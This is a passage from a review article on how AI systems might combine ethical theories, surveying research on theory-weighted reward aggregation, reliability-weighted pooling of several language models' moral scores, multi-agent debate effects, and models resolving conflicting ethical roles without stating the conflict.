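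It is also doubtful whether the copies represent their theories. The crowdworkers who labelled the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person in the sentence, not that of everyone affected. The deontological copy outputs the probability that an action is wrong, not how wrong the action is, so it could give the same probability for stealing a pen and committing murder.

Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge 20 pairs of sentences, four of which gave too little context. On the other 16, the students agreed with the combined system 14 times and with Delphi, a model trained directly on people's everyday moral judgments, 13 times. All three said that neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gives reasons.

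### Rewards from five theories

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to train an agent by reinforcement learning. They prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to judge each situation five times: as a consequentialist, as a deontologist, and from the standpoints of virtue ethics, the ethics of care and social justice. Each time, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. The system then combines the five sets of beliefs:

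1. It measures how far each theory's beliefs are, on average, from those of the other four.
2. It gives each theory a weight inversely proportional to that distance, so a theory counts for more if it agrees with the rest.
3. It increases the weight of theories that spread their belief evenly, which leaves less for a theory that firmly backs one action.
4. It averages the beliefs using these weights.
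5. It combines the average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence. Here this amounts to raising each action's average to the fifth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose four theories put 0.7 on the first of two actions and 0.3 on the second, while a fifth puts 0.1 and 0.9. A plain average gives the first action 0.58. This method cuts the fifth theory's weight from 20% to about 4% and gives the first action about 0.97.

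Engineers developed the method to combine readings from several sensors, where a sensor that disagrees with four others is probably faulty. An ethical theory that disagrees with four others may be right, or may be the view of a fifth of the residents. Splitting a theory into two near-identical versions would also raise the weight of both, because they agree with each other.

The agent first learns its ordinary task. In a second round of training, its reward is the combined belief in the action it takes, minus a penalty for straying from what it learned before. Dubey and colleagues tried this in two simulated worlds.

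In the first task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. There are 11 babies on the grid, five of them crying. The robot calms a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its square. In the second, a car on a five-lane road must avoid collisions and unnecessary lane changes, but it can also rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic by driving through their positions.

Dubey and colleagues compared the agent with three others. One learned only the basic task, and another also received a hand-written reward, such as 1 point for calming a baby and −1 for waking one. The third learned from simulated human feedback, generated by programs that followed preset ethical rules.

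In the milk world, the agent trained on the five theories handled the babies better than the one with simulated human feedback, but the agent with the hand-written reward did best. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby was to the right, explained why waking it would be wrong, and then moved right. The larger GPT-4o was better at this kind of spatial reasoning.

In the driving task, the hand-written reward led to many rescues but also excessive lane changes and collisions. The agent with simulated human feedback rescued about ten grandmothers and had about four collisions per run. The agent trained on the five theories rescued more grandmothers and still drove reasonably well, though it collided more often than the agent trained only to drive.

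Dubey and colleagues also tried a majority vote, a plain average, and a rule that uses the highest belief assigned to an action under any theory. Their own method generally did best on the ethical goals, except for avoiding lane changes. But the experimenters chose those goals in advance, and the theories are unlikely to conflict over waking babies. The results are therefore better evidence that a language model can pass on fairly obvious moral aims than of how to settle a real conflict. People's credences would have fit most naturally as weights in the average, but every theory had a weight of 1.

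### Pooling several models' judgments

Language models can also disagree about what a single theory implies. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools the scores of several models for each theory. The models score people's conduct in 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model gives scores from 0 to 1 under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

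The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden yes-or-no answer under each theory. It starts with a guess at how reliable each model is, estimates the answers from that, updates the reliabilities from the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A model has more influence if its scores clearly separate conduct the pool finds acceptable from conduct it doesn't. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.66 for acceptable conduct and 0.42 for unacceptable conduct, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 for Llama 2 13B.

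To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random to the four real ones. Under a plain average, the pooled verdicts agreed with the fake model more than with any real one, because the real models' scores were mostly near the middle. If 0.5 divides acceptable from unacceptable, a score of 0 or 1 from the fake model decides the verdict whenever the other four average between 0.375 and 0.625. Weighting the models by reliability nearly eliminated the fake model's influence.

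But "reliable" here only means close to the other models. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and they don't compare the pooled verdicts with people's. If most models misapply deontology in the same way, the method will treat the one that applies it correctly as unreliable.

The researchers also adjusted how Llama 2 13B represents the words for the two theories on which it agreed least with the pool. On a scale from 0 to 100, its agreement rose from 38 to 59 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism. When the pool consisted of four versions of Llama, adjusting the weakest one slightly reduced its agreement, because the four had little consensus for it to learn.

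The pooled scores for justice and virtue had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for deontology and utilitarianism. If a designer listed justice and virtue as separate theories, the two would often vote the same way.

### Letting models discuss a case

A designer could have the models discuss a dilemma before scoring it, instead of pooling scores they gave separately. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested discussion with six models. Two or three copies of the same model discussed a dilemma for up to six rounds and rated how acceptable it was to cause harm for the greater good. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing a person to their death, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. When the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch, ratings didn't change significantly.

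Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Among the models, GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a rule when the benefit was large, while Qwen3 became more likely to break rules in general. Since each group consisted of copies of one model, the shift came from the discussion and not from differences in starting views. If the models that score actions for a care robot discussed them first, the robot could become more utilitarian without any change in the residents' credences.

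Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, compared the decisions of groups of language models with those of humans. Five different models voted privately on 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and then debated for up to five rounds. They agreed unanimously in 94.7% of cases, but the average gap between their preferences and those of human participants grew from 0.209 to 0.315. For choices between humans and animals, it grew from 0.03 to 0.37, because the groups settled on simple rules such as always saving the humans.

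Majority voting could produce some of that change even without discussion. If four of the five models always save the humans and one never does, their individual votes favour humans 80% of the time, but a majority decision favours them every time. The debate also brought the models' choices closer to people's on gender and age.

The format of a discussion can matter too, as the title of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) indicates. In one of the paper's formats, two models take turns, and the second sees the first one's verdict before giving its own, so the two verdicts are not independent even in the first round.

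### Why agreement among models is not credence

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put the trolley problem to eight models. Seven said they would pull the lever, and one declined to choose. Asked about pushing a person in front of the trolley, six said they would not, one said it would, and one again declined to choose. Of the models that answered, 86% opposed pushing, but such figures are not necessarily a substitute for a survey.

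But that percentage can't serve as a credence, because it is neither anyone's confidence in a theory nor the share of a population that holds one. Companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so eight models that agree provide much less evidence than eight people who reached the same view separately. A designer could also change the percentage by adding three more versions of one model, even if nobody's moral views changed.

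A language model could still help with a survey of residents, for example by explaining the theories in plain words. If it answers in the residents' place, someone has to check its answers against theirs. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a more ambitious idea, an agent that revises its own credences from experience, but leave it to future research.

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel et al., 2026) describes a system trained to divide a total weight of 1 among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics for each case it reads. The system classified cases with 88.89% accuracy on a benchmark of 450. These credence-like weights measure how well each theory fits the reasoning in a text, not how strongly anyone believes the theory. A story about a broken promise might get a high weight for deontology because promises are a typical deontological concern. A robot that used this weight as a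 credence would then favour deontology, even if everyone in the home were a utilitarian.

### What happens without a voting rule

A designer could skip the vote by telling one model to be partly utilitarian and partly deontological. The prompts that Dubey and colleagues use have a place for the credence in each theory, but they fill it only with 1 or 0. If the designer entered 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 instead, the model would have to weigh the theories itself.

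Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, show what can go wrong. They gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of conflicting roles with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. One of the eight pairs was a strict Kantian deontologist and a committed utilitarian. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models recognised a conflict 72% of the time. When they had an ordinary task to do, they stated the conflict in only 22% of answers. Another model sorted the answers by how they handled the conflict:

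| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Takes one side | 45% |
| Blends the two roles into one position | 30% |
| Presents the two views separately | 23% |
| Declines to answer | 2% |

Even among the blended answers, 35% leaned towards one role. A check of the labels by a second model gave 54%, so the exact share is uncertain, but it was substantial by both counts.

For the deontologist and the utilitarian, only about one answer in six blended the two views. The order of the names also affected the answers. On a scale from −2 for fully deontological to 2 for fully utilitarian, they averaged −0.25 when the prompt named the deontologist first and −0.55 when it named the utilitarian first. Under an explicit voting rule, the order of the theories doesn't affect the result once the scores are fixed. Anyone with the scores and credences can also recalculate the result, whereas a user who reads a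 one-sided answer may not know that the theories conflicted.

Larger models may handle such conflicts more openly, but they would still need a rule. The prompt in *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, lets the model choose a rule for each situation. The options include following the most defensible theory, picking the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the worst outcome. As the care robot's case shows, such rules can favour different actions even when the credences are the same, so the model's choice of rule can determine the result.

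### Use outside experiments

A search of research preprints found no deployed agent that votes over ethical theories with credences elicited from people, though it could have missed a commercial product not described in a paper. Szabo and Modgil suggest, as future work, that an AI system could use one person's credences to support its decisions as they arise.

The researchers who built the closest systems are cautious about using them. Takeshita and colleagues advise against relying on their system's output to make decisions. Dubey and colleagues consider theirs suitable for routine, low-stakes jobs such as helping in a kitchen. They say that ratings from several human evaluators could eventually replace the language model's feedback, and they propose studies in which people would judge the agent's decisions in the milk and driving worlds. A care home would also need to know whether residents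 accept an action chosen using their own credences, especially when it goes against the theory they find most plausible.
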